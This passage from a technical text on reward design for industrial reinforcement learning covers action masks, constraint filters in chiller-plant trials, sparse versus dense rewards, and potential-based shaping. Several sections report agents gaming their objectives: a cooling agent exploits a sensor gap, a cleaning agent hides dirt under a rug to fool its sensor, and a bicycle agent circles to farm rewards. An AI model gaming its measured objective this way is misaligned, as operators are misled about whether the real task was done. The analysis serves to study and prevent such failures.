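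Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025), in *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used masking to assign tasks to workstations. With three workstations and five tasks, the assignment table can be filled in 32,768 ways, but only 1,024 give each task to at most one workstation. The mask also enforces the order of tasks, the capacity of each workstation and the supply of parts. A PPO agent with the mask found the shortest schedule within about 400 episodes. A second PPO agent, which had no mask and received a negative reward for infeasible actions, never converged on that schedule.

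A correct mask guarantees that the agent never takes a forbidden action, even at the start of training. To build one, the engineers must be able to tell from the plant's present state whether an action is allowed. This is easy for "do not use a busy press" and much harder for "do not let the water get too warm", because the temperature also depends on later weather and demand. If the rules conflict, the mask may forbid every action, so the engineers have to decide in advance what the plant should do in that case.

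### Overruling the agent

A safety layer, or *shield*, replaces the agent's action only if the action would break a rule. On the waste line, a shield could empty any container that reached 38 units. It would fail if both presses were busy, because a container overflows above 40 units. A reliable shield would have to predict inflow and keep a press free in time, so it needs a model of the plant and a safe fallback action. If the rule is too strict for the equipment, there may be no safe action.

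Another approach is to prove that the trained policy never needs overruling. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, using eight simulated zones in Morocco with a comfort range of 20 to 26 °C. They first trained agents on a weighted sum of energy and comfort. Under hand-written rules, at least one zone was outside the range 46.6% of the time. An agent trained with SAC reduced that to 37.8% and used 27.6% less energy than the rules. A PPO agent reduced it to 15.4% but used only 2.4% less energy than the rules.

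Neither result is close to a hard guarantee, so for the proof the researchers retrained the PPO agent with 99% of the weight on comfort. They then estimated that the temperature after one step could differ by at most about 1 °C between two similar situations. If every recorded temperature is inside the limits by more than that, similar unrecorded situations should be safe too.

The proof is weak because its estimates are the largest effects found in simulated data, and the true effects could be larger. The theorem also requires the recorded temperatures to lie between about 21 and 25 °C, but Ziadi and colleagues report only that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C. They give no energy figure for the retrained policy, so how the extra safety affects energy use is unknown.

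### Trials in two working cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a learning agent on the chiller plants of a university campus and a commercial complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The researchers came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provides building management systems. The reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy the plant used. The researchers left comfort and equipment safety out of the reward and covered them with 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on later sensor readings, such as water temperatures.

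The agent combined a mask with predictions. Every five minutes, a program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading over the next 15 minutes. The program discarded a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation broke a limit, which left a wider margin where the networks' predictions differed more. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it tried a promising but less certain option to learn more.

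Luo and colleagues considered putting the 24 sensor limits into the reward as penalties, since small violations were acceptable. They found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". This may be partly because the facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation broke a rule, but had never needed to write their rules as formulas. It was also impossible to guarantee that the readings would stay within their limits, because future readings depend partly on the weather. The filter was a compromise that keeps them there as long as the predictions are right.

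Each trial lasted three months. The agent and the existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, partly by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers did less work. In the trial with published constraint results, it kept within the sensor limits about as often as the existing controller.

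Other plants could save more or less than this. The team had tuned the existing controllers before the trials, so a plant with untuned controllers might save more. But the trials ran between the cooler and warmer seasons, and the agent saved the most in cool weather with low demand, so savings over a hot summer might be smaller.

Much of the trouble on site came from the constraints. When some conflicted, the filter left no actions, and control returned automatically to the existing controller. Others were too strict, which the team noticed when the existing controller took useful actions that the agent was not allowed to take. Some limits were so tight that both the agent and the existing controller broke them. One temperature limit was a formula that combined six measurements and managers' settings. The researchers worked with Trane and the facility managers to relax or correct the rules.

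The old controller had used many of the same settings throughout its records, so prediction networks trained on those records learned to ignore the agent's actions. The team chose the networks' inputs more carefully and trained them only on data from days when the agent was in control, though the old controller had produced about ten times as much. Sensor readings also got stuck, jumped or came in different units from the limits.

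The researchers used a hand-written rule, rather than the agent, to choose how many chillers to run, which was the only decision in the simulator's easiest task. Chillers at these sites could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so choosing well meant predicting demand two hours ahead.

### When the constraint is wrong

Constraints are formulas too, so they can differ from what the operators want. In one of the trials, the water supply had a limit of 45 °F, measured by a sensor in the main pipe. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher, and the agent learned that it could set that chiller to 47 °F and still get a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues list this among the agent's improvements, which is right if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the pipe's sensor was reading low, the water was above the limit even though the constraint was satisfied.

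*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a similar gap between a sensor's reading and the actual state of the environment. A simulated robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor counts a covered cell as clean. An agent trained on the sensor's count scored 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered nothing to the bin. Osei then added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and another for ending the episode with undelivered dirt. With these costs, the agent covered nothing, delivered two of the four patches and again scored 23.

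Osei describes this as constrained learning, but the multiplier stayed fixed at 2, so it was a penalty in the reward. That size is easy to justify here, because covering a patch adds 1 to the sensor's count and incurs a penalty of 2, so the agent loses by doing it. The penalty did not teach the agent to clean, though. Training also used 20 demonstrations of correct cleaning, and in an earlier version, where new data overwrote them, the number of deliveries fell back towards the first agent's.

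In this small world, the increase in the sensor's count over any episode equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. If a program stopped the agent after K costly events, the number of deliveries would be at least the increase in the count minus K. Osei has not yet trained an agent with such a cap. In the final test of the penalised agent, the count rose by 3, with two deliveries and a cost of 1. The agent had covered no dirt, so this cost can only have come from dirt it was still carrying at the end, although Osei writes that it never abandoned any.

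This exact match was possible because Osei knew every way to fool the sensor. A real cleaning robot might push dirt under a cupboard, which neither cost would catch. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. When engineers cannot write the constraint, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) proposes learning both the cost and its limit from people's preferences, but the learned versions could also be wrong.

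A constraint can also be a poor stand-in for the real requirement. Another easy task in the cooling simulator requires at least one chiller to run but still sets no temperature limit. Its best policy runs one chiller however hot the weather is. This looks more sensible than running none, and on a mild day an operator might not notice anything wrong.

Constraints are still easier for operators to understand than reward weights. A facility manager can say whether 45 °F is the right limit for the water, but probably not whether 0.001 is the right weight for carbon emissions. Limits that are too strict are also usually easy to notice. In the trials, they left the agent with no actions or kept it from copying a useful move by the old controller. A missing limit is harder to notice because the first sign may be an unusually low energy bill, which can look like good performance.

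## Choosing between frequent and late rewards

Suppose an agent schedules thirty orders on a factory floor, placing them one at a time. The engineers can score each placement immediately or wait and score the finished schedule. Scoring the finished schedule can measure exactly what the engineers want, but the agent then has to learn which of its thirty decisions made the schedule good or bad. Scoring each placement gives the agent immediate feedback, but may reward a placement that takes floor space a later order needs.

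### Why long delays slow learning

On the waste line, the reward for emptying a slow container can be 300 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is then worth 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its full value. With 0.999, it is worth 74%. At 0.99, an immediate reward of 0.06 outweighs a reward of 1 that comes 300 steps later. Even without a competing early reward, the agent has to detect a difference of 0.05 between a good decision and a bad one, and the errors in its estimates can easily be larger.

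Raising the discount factor restores the value of the late reward but can remove the incentive to reach it quickly. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a short corridor with a reward of 1 at one end. With a discount factor of 1, an agent in the middle can wander first and still collect the full reward, so it gains nothing by going straight there. With a factor of 0, only the last step before the reward has any value. With a factor of 0.9, the shortest route is the best one.

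A higher discount factor also makes the return noisier, because it gives more weight to chance events in later steps. Suppose that each of 300 steps adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the return, and that one decision changes the return by 1. Without discounting, the return has a standard deviation of √300, or about 17, which hides the decision's effect. Comparing two choices by their average returns would take about 2,400 episodes of each before the difference was twice its standard error. If the effect appeared in a single step's reward, comparing that reward would take only 8 trials of each. PPO reduces this noise by comparing each return with a learned prediction, and a later section covers stronger remedies.

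An agent that never reaches the rewarded event can't learn from a late reward, because every attempt earns zero and no action looks better than any other. Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated industrial arm to touch a 1 cm target anywhere within its reach. In one version, the agent earned 1 for each step at the target and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent had a 0.006% chance of reaching the target, so the first reward took two million steps on average. Their simulator can run that many steps in about 11 seconds, but a real arm moving at the same pace as the simulated one would need about 22 hours. Even in simulation, PPO failed to learn the task from this reward.

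### Late rewards and rare rewards

A reward can be late without being rare. When a scheduling agent is rewarded at the end based on the schedule's length, every finished schedule earns a reward, and a slightly shorter one earns slightly more. The robot arm's reward, by contrast, is rare because almost every position earns exactly zero.

Vastola and Rajan mathematically separated the effects of rare and late rewards in *Spatial but not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (November 2026). They call rewards "spatially" sparse when they are rare across actions and outcomes, and "temporally" sparse when they come only after a long sequence of actions. In their model, an agent chooses a velocity at each time step, and its moves add up to its final position. It earns a bonus that falls off along a bell curve around a target, minus a small penalty for effort. A narrower curve makes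 the reward rarer, and more time steps before the bonus make it later.

When the agent starts well away from the target, the time it needs to learn is proportional to

e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the initial distance from the target divided by the target's effective size. The effective size grows with the agent's random exploration, because scattered attempts hit a small target more often. By this formula, starting at d = 6 instead of d = 4 makes learning nearly 10,000 times slower. The number of time steps had no such effect. Lateness only added a shorter phase after the agent had learned to reach the target, in which it straightened its path to save effort.

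An agent can also avoid part of the slowdown caused by rare rewards by exploring widely while it is far from the target and more narrowly as it gets closer. The learning time then grows with the cube of the distance to the target instead of exponentially, but it still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent has to be right.

The model leaves out much of what makes late rewards hard. Its equations average over a very large number of episodes, which removes the noise in the 2,400-episode example. The agent also learns separate settings for each time step and doesn't react to what happens during an episode, a simplification that Vastola and Rajan acknowledge. Because the agent's final position is the sum of its moves, a later move can always correct an earlier one.

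In a plant, a single wrong action may undo the waiting, in which case a longer delay makes the reward rarer as well as later. Suppose an untrained agent on the eleven-container line picks at random among its 12 actions and a press is always available. The chance that it leaves a particular container alone for 300 steps is (11/12)³⁰⁰, or about one in 200 billion. Busy presses would block many attempts and improve the odds. For a container that fills in 30 steps, the chance that the agent leaves it alone that long is about 7%.

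A late reward can work over long episodes if the policy reaches it often enough in training. In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated robot to fit pegs, gears, nuts and connectors onto a standard test board. One policy had to place ten parts in any order and received its success reward only when all ten were in place. It succeeded 84% of the time, in episodes that could last 150 seconds, or 3,750 steps. The training method starts many episodes with the work partly done, which makes the reward much easier to find but also shortens some of the delays.

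### What each kind of reward offers

Agents usually learn faster from dense rewards, and engineers can see early whether an agent is learning at all. These advantages matter most when experience is hard to collect. Dense rewards can also match the goal exactly. If the goal is a sum, such as total energy use, scoring each step instead of the total at the end does not change which policy is best, provided that later rewards are not discounted.

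When a reward penalizes each increase in a schedule's length (its makespan) as it occurs, the penalties add up to the final length. The agent therefore becomes short-sighted only if the discount factor is low enough to make postponing an increase worthwhile. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* nonetheless calls step-by-step makespan rewards short-sighted, including this one.

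A frequent reward may still be partly late, like the purity score on the waste line. *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* (2021) describes a frequent reward that closely follows the makespan during training, but part of each decision's effect appears only later.

The argument for sparse rewards is that engineers can often recognise success without knowing how to achieve it. For example, they can write "the part is within 1 mm of its final position" as a formula. A dense reward for the same task needs intermediate terms, which may favour the wrong behaviour. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

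*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that a reward term based on distance to the goal can create artificial local optima, states where every small change looks worse. For example, a robot arm behind an obstacle may have to move away from the target before it can reach it. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compared two reward functions that each gave every state its own value, and the agent learned much faster with one than with the other. In the faster one, all the intermediate rewards were negative so that the agent would not prefer them to reaching the goal.

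Extra penalties can also give the agent a reason to end the episode early, as Roy warns. When Weihing and Eivazi added a large penalty for acceleration, their arm learned to collide immediately. A simple reward of −1 per step would carry the same risk in any task where a crash ends the episode.

### The Munich comparison of 117 reward functions

Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*, tested the choice on a scheduling problem from a maker of special machinery. The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, first drew eight design principles from earlier studies. Each is a decision about the reward:

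- which performance figures to include
- whether to pay after each action, at the end, or both
- whether the reward changes continuously or in steps
- what curve it follows
- whether its values are positive, negative or both
- whether to rescale it
- how to handle forbidden actions
- whether to penalise missed targets

These decisions have 21 options between them, which makes 1,728 combinations. The researchers tested 117 reward functions, changing one decision at a time and usually building on the best version so far.

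The task covers the last stage of production, when each machine occupies floor space while staff install and commission it. The floor has six modules of four fields each, and an order needs one, two or four fields. The agent takes the orders in turn and chooses a place and a start date for each. An order may not use an occupied field, start before its machine arrives or run past the end of the planning period. If the agent makes an invalid choice, the schedule stays the same and it has to choose again. The agents trained with PPO in episodes of 30 orders drawn from a database of 10,971. For testing, each trained agent planned five sets of 30 consecutive orders ten times, which gave 50 schedules per agent.

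The first reward function gave 1 for an order that did not wait, 0.5 for a short wait and 0 for a longer one. Replacing these steps with a smooth curve made little difference. The best of the early versions gave (1 − w)² for each order, where w is the waiting time on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward function | Mean wait (days) | Delivered on time |
|---|---|---|
| First version, in steps | 16.3 | 42.7% |
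| (1 − w)² for each order | about 16 | about 48% |
| Best of the 117 | 12.8 | 49.5% |
| Worst published results | 42.3 | 13.5% |

Wegmann and colleagues then added a term that the agent received only at the end of the episode, equal to (1 − mean waiting time)², with 25, 50 or 75% of the weight. All three mixtures did worse than the per-order reward alone. Three rewards with no per-order part did even worse.

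Strong penalties for forbidden actions also made results much worse, probably because an untrained agent makes many forbidden choices and the penalties obscure the much smaller differences in reward between good and bad legal placements. An action mask would avoid this by blocking forbidden choices, since a program can check all three rules against the current schedule. Widening the reward range from 0–1 to 0–16 also made results worse. If this only multiplied every reward by 16, the best policy stayed the same, and the results worsened because the learning algorithm worked poorly with larger numbers.

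The comparison changes the goal slightly as well as the timing of the reward, so the evidence on timing is less clear than it appears. Suppose one order waits the maximum time and another does not wait at all. The per-order rewards total 1, compared with 0.5 if both orders wait half the maximum. The late term is 0.25 in either case.

The late term was also small. The agent could earn the per-order reward 30 times but the late term only once, so even with 75% of the weight it contributed at most 0.75, compared with up to 7.5 from the orders. The mixtures were therefore mostly weaker versions of the original reward. Wegmann and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The failure of the purely sparse rewards is better evidence against rewarding the agent late, and discounting can't explain much of it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the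 default in the software they used, a reward 29 steps away keeps about 75% of its value, although repeated forbidden choices could lengthen the episode and reduce that value further.

Another uncertainty is when the agent received the winning reward, which Wegmann and colleagues do not specify. The reward's formula, (1 − mean waiting time)³, uses the same average as the late term, but the agent could have received the reward after each order, based on the orders placed so far.

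The researchers point out that they tested only one use case, and that changing one decision at a time may miss the best combination. For instance, a late reward might need a different discount factor or more training. They also don't compare their agents with a hand-written scheduling rule, and even the best agent delivered only about half the orders on time. Still, the large spread in results shows that the choice of reward function can determine whether an agent is useful for this task.

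*Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing* (2026) offers a cleaner test of timing. Its agent packs items into as few bins as possible by repeatedly merging two partly filled bins. One version of the agent earned 1 for each merge, while another received only a penalty at the end, of 1 for each bin used. Both rewards rank finished packings in the same order, but the agent rewarded only at the end never did better than the one rewarded at each merge.

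### Where sparse rewards matched or beat dense ones

Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to align crystals for materials research. The agent receives an X-ray pattern and turns the crystal by up to 10 degrees around each of two axes. It succeeds if it brings the crystal to within 5 degrees of a target orientation in at most 50 steps. The dense reward gave the agent points for each reduction in the angle to the target, with early progress counting more, plus 100 for success. The sparse version replaced the progress rewards with −1 per step.

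The sparse agent learned more slowly but performed as well as the dense one by the end of training. The task suits a sparse reward because the steps are large compared with the target. The comparison also used cubic crystals, which have several equivalent orientations, so the agent could succeed in several places. Oppliger and colleagues still chose the dense reward because it made learning faster and more reliable.

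Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer advantage for sparse rewards. Their main test used a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target and stay there. One version of the reward subtracted the distance to the target at each step and gave 1 inside it. Another gave −1 per step until the arm reached the target and almost stopped moving. Vasan and colleagues treat this second version as an extreme case of a sparse reward despite its frequency, because it never changes and the agent learns only from how long the episode lasts.

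Agents learned faster from the distance reward (dense) than from the constant penalty (sparse). After training, however, the sparse-reward agents reached the target about three times as fast on the easier version of the task and twice as fast on the harder one, and they stayed there longer. When the researchers scored both groups with the distance reward, the sparse-reward agents matched the dense-reward agents on the easier version and beat them on the harder one. The dense-reward agents had therefore failed to find the best policy under their own reward, so at least part of the problem was in the learning.

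The agents trained with the sparse reward also got more practice at reaching the target. Under that reward, a constant penalty, an episode ended when the agent reached the target, and a new one began. Under the distance reward, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so an agent that reached the target early stayed there for the rest. Some of the sparse agents' advantage may have come from the extra practice rather than from the reward. On two real robot arms that learned from camera images, the sparse agents were only marginally faster, though they again stayed on the target longer.

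Vasan and colleagues also kept their reward from giving the arm an incentive to fail early. If the arm ran out of time, they moved it to a new starting position, penalized it for the reset and continued the same episode, so the penalties stopped only when the arm reached the target.

The assembly experiments by Zhang and colleagues gave the largest differences. Their sparse reward paid 1 when a part was within 1 mm of its final position. The dense version added small payments at each step for holding the gripper near the part and for turning the part the right way. Both versions also charged for rapid or forceful movement. The success rates in simulation were:

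| Training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 20 parts | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| A separate policy for each part | 81.4% | 78.3% |

The reward made little difference with separate policies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in joint training the extra terms favoured different partial solutions for different shapes. These terms may also have made finishing less attractive. An episode ended on success but could otherwise last 375 steps. If each term could approach its maximum weight of 0.01 at every step, an agent that held a well-turned part without fitting it could collect up to 7.5 before discounting, compared with 1 for finishing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the separate policies usually finished the task with the same reward formula.

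### Shares of the goal and hints towards it

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the dense rewards measure. In the Munich study, the per-order reward measures one order's share of the waiting time, which is close to what the company wants to reduce. In bin packing, the reward for each merge is an exact share of the goal. Rewarding such shares early gives the agent more information with little risk of misleading it. Rewards for distance and alignment encourage behavior that is meant to lead to the goal, but an agent can earn them without getting there.

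The bin-packing study also tested a hint, an extra reward for merging fuller bins. With the hint, the average gap from the reference solution fell from 11.88% to 10.47% on one family of problems. Over the whole benchmark, the gap was 3.81%, worse than the 2.66% of a simple rule that places the largest items first. Tightly filled bins indicated a good solution only in some problems. The next section covers whether engineers can add hints without changing the best policy.

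The other difference is how often an untrained agent finds the sparse reward. Vasan and colleagues suggest that engineers count how often the initial policy reaches the goal in 20,000 steps before they start training. In their experiments, reaching the goal about ten times was enough. All four of their real robots reached that number and learned from camera images with 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience.

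Weihing and Eivazi's failed sparse-reward agent fits the rule well, although they present it as evidence against this work. Their untrained arm needed two million steps per hit, about a thousand times as many as the rule allows. The threshold of ten may differ between algorithms, though. Vasan and colleagues used SAC, which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. PPO uses each batch of experience for only a few updates and then discards it, so it may need more frequent hits.

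Engineers can often raise the number of hits without changing the reward, most simply by adjusting the time limit. One of the real robot arms hit its target about 13 times with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds, but only about 8 times with 30 seconds, probably because the long limit left it stuck in unhelpful positions.

Zhang and colleagues instead started episodes with parts on the table, in the gripper or almost in place, and favoured starting states from which the policy currently succeeded about half the time. Trained this way with a sparse reward and about 256,000 simulated robots running in parallel, the policy reached 97.4% success. With the same starting states but without this preference, it reached 84.3%.

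Earlier training can also help a robot reach the goal often enough to learn from a sparse reward. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot hand first practised moving varied objects, then learned a tight insertion from a sparse reward in 4 hours. A hand trained from scratch with a dense reward took over 100 hours, and balanced the peg on its thumb instead of gripping it firmly. *SRSA* (2025) starts each new assembly task from a policy learned on another task. This made a sparse reward workable where an existing method that learned from scratch had struggled.

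These successes needed either a goal that was easy to find or a lot of simulated experience. When Zhang and colleagues trained with about 1,000 parallel robots instead of 256,000, their sparse reward produced only 38.6% success, although their dense reward produced only about 12%. A plant whose simulator runs only slightly faster than real time could not collect nearly as much experience, so its engineers would have more reason to reward partial progress toward the goal.

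## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the best policy

Suppose a robot has to put four parts in a tray. The finished set earns 10 and ends the episode. To help the robot learn, the engineers add a reward of 1 for each part it places. The robot can also take parts out, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, filling the tray in four steps earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ × 11 ≈ 13.6

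A robot that puts one part in, takes it out and repeats this forever earns 1 at every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The engineers only wanted to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*, but the best policy now never fills the tray.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of this mistake involved a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance the bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. The agent had to learn both skills at once, and it could not reach the goal while it kept falling over. They therefore borrowed the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology and gave the agent rewards along the way.

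In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016). It earned rewards on half of each circle and received no penalty on the other half, just as there is no penalty for removing a part from the tray.

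Researchers were shaping rewards for robots by 1992, when Gullapalli and Barto trained one to press keys (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011). None of this early work gave a rule for determining whether an added reward would change the best policy.

### Hints that cancel along the way

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found such a rule in 1999. The engineers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. At each step the agent receives an extra reward of

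F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the policies that are best with this extra reward are exactly the ones that are best without it.

The proof that Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives for tasks that end needs only addition. Over three steps, the extra rewards contribute the following to the return:

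[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. Over N steps, the same cancelling leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not choose its starting state, so subtracting Φ(s₀) changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The other term is zero if the last state has zero potential. In a task that never ends, it approaches zero as N grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

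Because every return falls by the same amount, the gaps between policies stay the same too. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal. A policy whose return is 0.5 below the best with shaping is also 0.5 below the best without it. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

In the tray example, the engineers can make the potential equal to the number of parts in the tray, and zero once the set is finished. The robot then earns:

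| Action | Task reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place first part | 0 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 | 0.99 |
| Place second part | 0 | 0.99 × 2 − 1 | 0.98 |
| Place third part | 0 | 0.99 × 3 − 2 | 0.97 |
| Place fourth part | 10 | 0 − 3 | 7 |
| Take out the only part | 0 | 0 − 1 | −1 |

Filling the tray earns 9.70 after discounting, the same as the reward of 10 for the finished set would earn on its own. Placing a part earns 0.99, and taking it out one step later earns −1, which discounts to −0.99. The loop therefore earns nothing, however often the robot repeats it. The robot still gets an immediate reward for each of the first three parts, but finishing the set or removing the parts cancels those rewards.

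### When other hints are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the formula is necessary, in a limited sense. For any hint that does not have this form, there is a plant and a task reward for which the hint changes the best policy. The same hint may be harmless in another plant. For example, if the parts locked into the tray and the robot could not remove them, the original reward of 1 per part would be harmless. Finishing would still earn 13.6, while placing three parts and stopping would earn about 3.

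Grześ reaches a similar conclusion differently, by writing the search for the best policy as a linear program, in which the shaping terms reduce to a constant that no policy can affect. Engineers who use a hint of another form would have to design it around the plant's transition probabilities, or how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The potential formula is for engineers who don't know these probabilities well. Those who do may be able to show that a simpler hint is safe.

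### Endings, discount factors and half-trained agents

The potential must be zero in every state where an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. The final step is then worth 100 + 10γ at the good exit and 1,000γ at the bad one, so the agent prefers the bad exit whenever γ is above about 0.1. Leaving the shaping term out of the last step doesn't fix this, because the potential of the state before that step then stays in the return.

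It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero when a time limit ends the episode. Suppose the engineers raise the potential to 10 per part to give a stronger hint, and set it to zero for a finished tray but not for an episode that stops after 50 steps. A robot that places three parts and then waits for the time limit earns 0.99⁵⁰ × 30, or about 18, compared with 9.7 for finishing. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit removes this incentive to wait. The same state can keep its usual potential when the episode doesn't end there.

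The one exception is when the learning software treats a time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. The task has not really ended, so the last state should keep its potential so that it cancels against the estimate.

Adding the same amount to every reward, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, causes a similar problem. With an extra 0.2 per step, a robot that waits forever beside the tray earns 20, while one that finishes earns only about 10.5 because its episode ends. (In a task where every episode has the same length, the addition would be harmless.)

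The potential at the end of an episode also matters when there are several agents. Lu and colleagues extended the guarantee to this case, where each agent may have its own potential. The formula then preserves the set of *equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Grześ describes a two-step game with possible outcomes of 10, 9 and −10. If the −10 outcome has a large potential that is left in place when the game ends, this creates a new equilibrium in which both agents act to reach −10.

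The γ in the shaping formula must also be the discount factor that the agent uses in training. If the engineers leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of 10 per part, the robot receives 10 for each of the first three parts and nothing for waiting. Placing three parts and then waiting gives a discounted total of 29.7, while finishing gives only 10.3 because the last step subtracts 30. With the correct formula, holding three parts gives a reward of 0.99 × 30 − 30 = −0.3 at every step. If the robot waits forever, these penalties cancel everything it earned by placing the parts.

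The size of the potential cannot change which policy is best, but it can affect whether the agent finds that policy during training. With a potential of 10 per part and everything set correctly, the step that completes the tray earns 10 − 30 = −20, while waiting one more step earns −0.3. Finishing is still better, because waiting forever earns −30 in total, but a half-trained agent may not have learned that and could spend much of its training holding three parts. With a potential of 1 per part, the last step earns 7 and the problem does not arise.

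The guarantee also applies to the task reward as written, even if that reward is misspecified. In the cleaning experiment described earlier, random exploration rarely found any reward, so Osei added a potential based on the robot's distance from the nearest dirt, or from the bin when it was carrying some. The robot still covered dirt instead of delivering it, because shaping had preserved the best policy for the sensor's count, which was not the best policy for real cleaning.

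### Cancelling rewards in job-shop scheduling

Some job-shop schedulers use rewards that cancel in this way. *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the reward described earlier, which subtracts each increase in the estimated shortest makespan. If H(s) is the estimate in state s, the reward for a decision that leads from s to s′ is H(s) − H(s′). This is the shaping formula with a potential of −H and a discount factor of 1.

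Over an episode, the rewards add up to the first estimate minus the final makespan. *Solving the Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling Problem Through an Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echeverria, Murua and Santana, 2023) gives the same derivation for its scheduler, provided the discount factor is 1. The agent needs no separate task reward, because the potential at the end is deliberately set to minus the makespan instead of zero. The leftover term that could mislead the tray robot is therefore the whole objective here.

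The agent can also receive the reward soon after the decision that earned it. In the earlier two-job example, job X needs two hours on machine A and then five on machine B, and job Y needs one hour on A. The first estimate is 7 hours. Putting Y first delays X by an hour and raises the estimate to 8. If the estimate accounts for busy machines, it rises as soon as the agent places Y; otherwise it rises one decision later, when the agent places X. The total reward is −1 in both cases, compared with 0 for putting X first. The waiting-jobs reward used by Park and colleagues scores the slower schedule higher.

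*RESCHED* (2026) trains its scheduler on the estimated makespan with a discount factor of 0.99, which breaks the exact match. In a schedule with 100 decisions, an increase in the estimate at the last decision counts only 37% as much as one at the first. A schedule that adds 20 hours at the end would receive a penalty of 7.4, while one that adds 10 hours at the start would receive a penalty of 10. Training would therefore favor the first schedule, even though it is 10 hours longer.

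This may matter little in practice. On random problems with ten jobs and ten machines, the *RESCHED* scheduler's makespans were on average 9.5% above the optimum, compared with 22.3% for the 2020 scheduler and 36.5% for the best simple rule. But the two learned schedulers have different neural networks, so the comparison does not show how much the discount factor worsened the schedules.

The simplest fix is to set the discount factor to 1, which is safe because every schedule ends. Engineers who want to keep a discount factor of 0.99 can instead set the reward to H(s) − γH(s′) at each step before the last and to H(s) minus the final makespan at the last step. Every schedule for the same jobs takes the same number of decisions, so the return equals the first estimate minus a fixed multiple of the makespan.

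The intermediate makespan estimates also cancel out when processing times are uncertain. *Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Stochastic Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problems* (2024) estimates the makespan in many random scenarios and rewards each decision by the change in the average estimate. Planners concerned about unusually long makespans can replace the average with a value that only a small share of scenarios exceeds. With a discount factor of 1, the rewards add up to the total change in the chosen measure.

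### The scheduled-area reward

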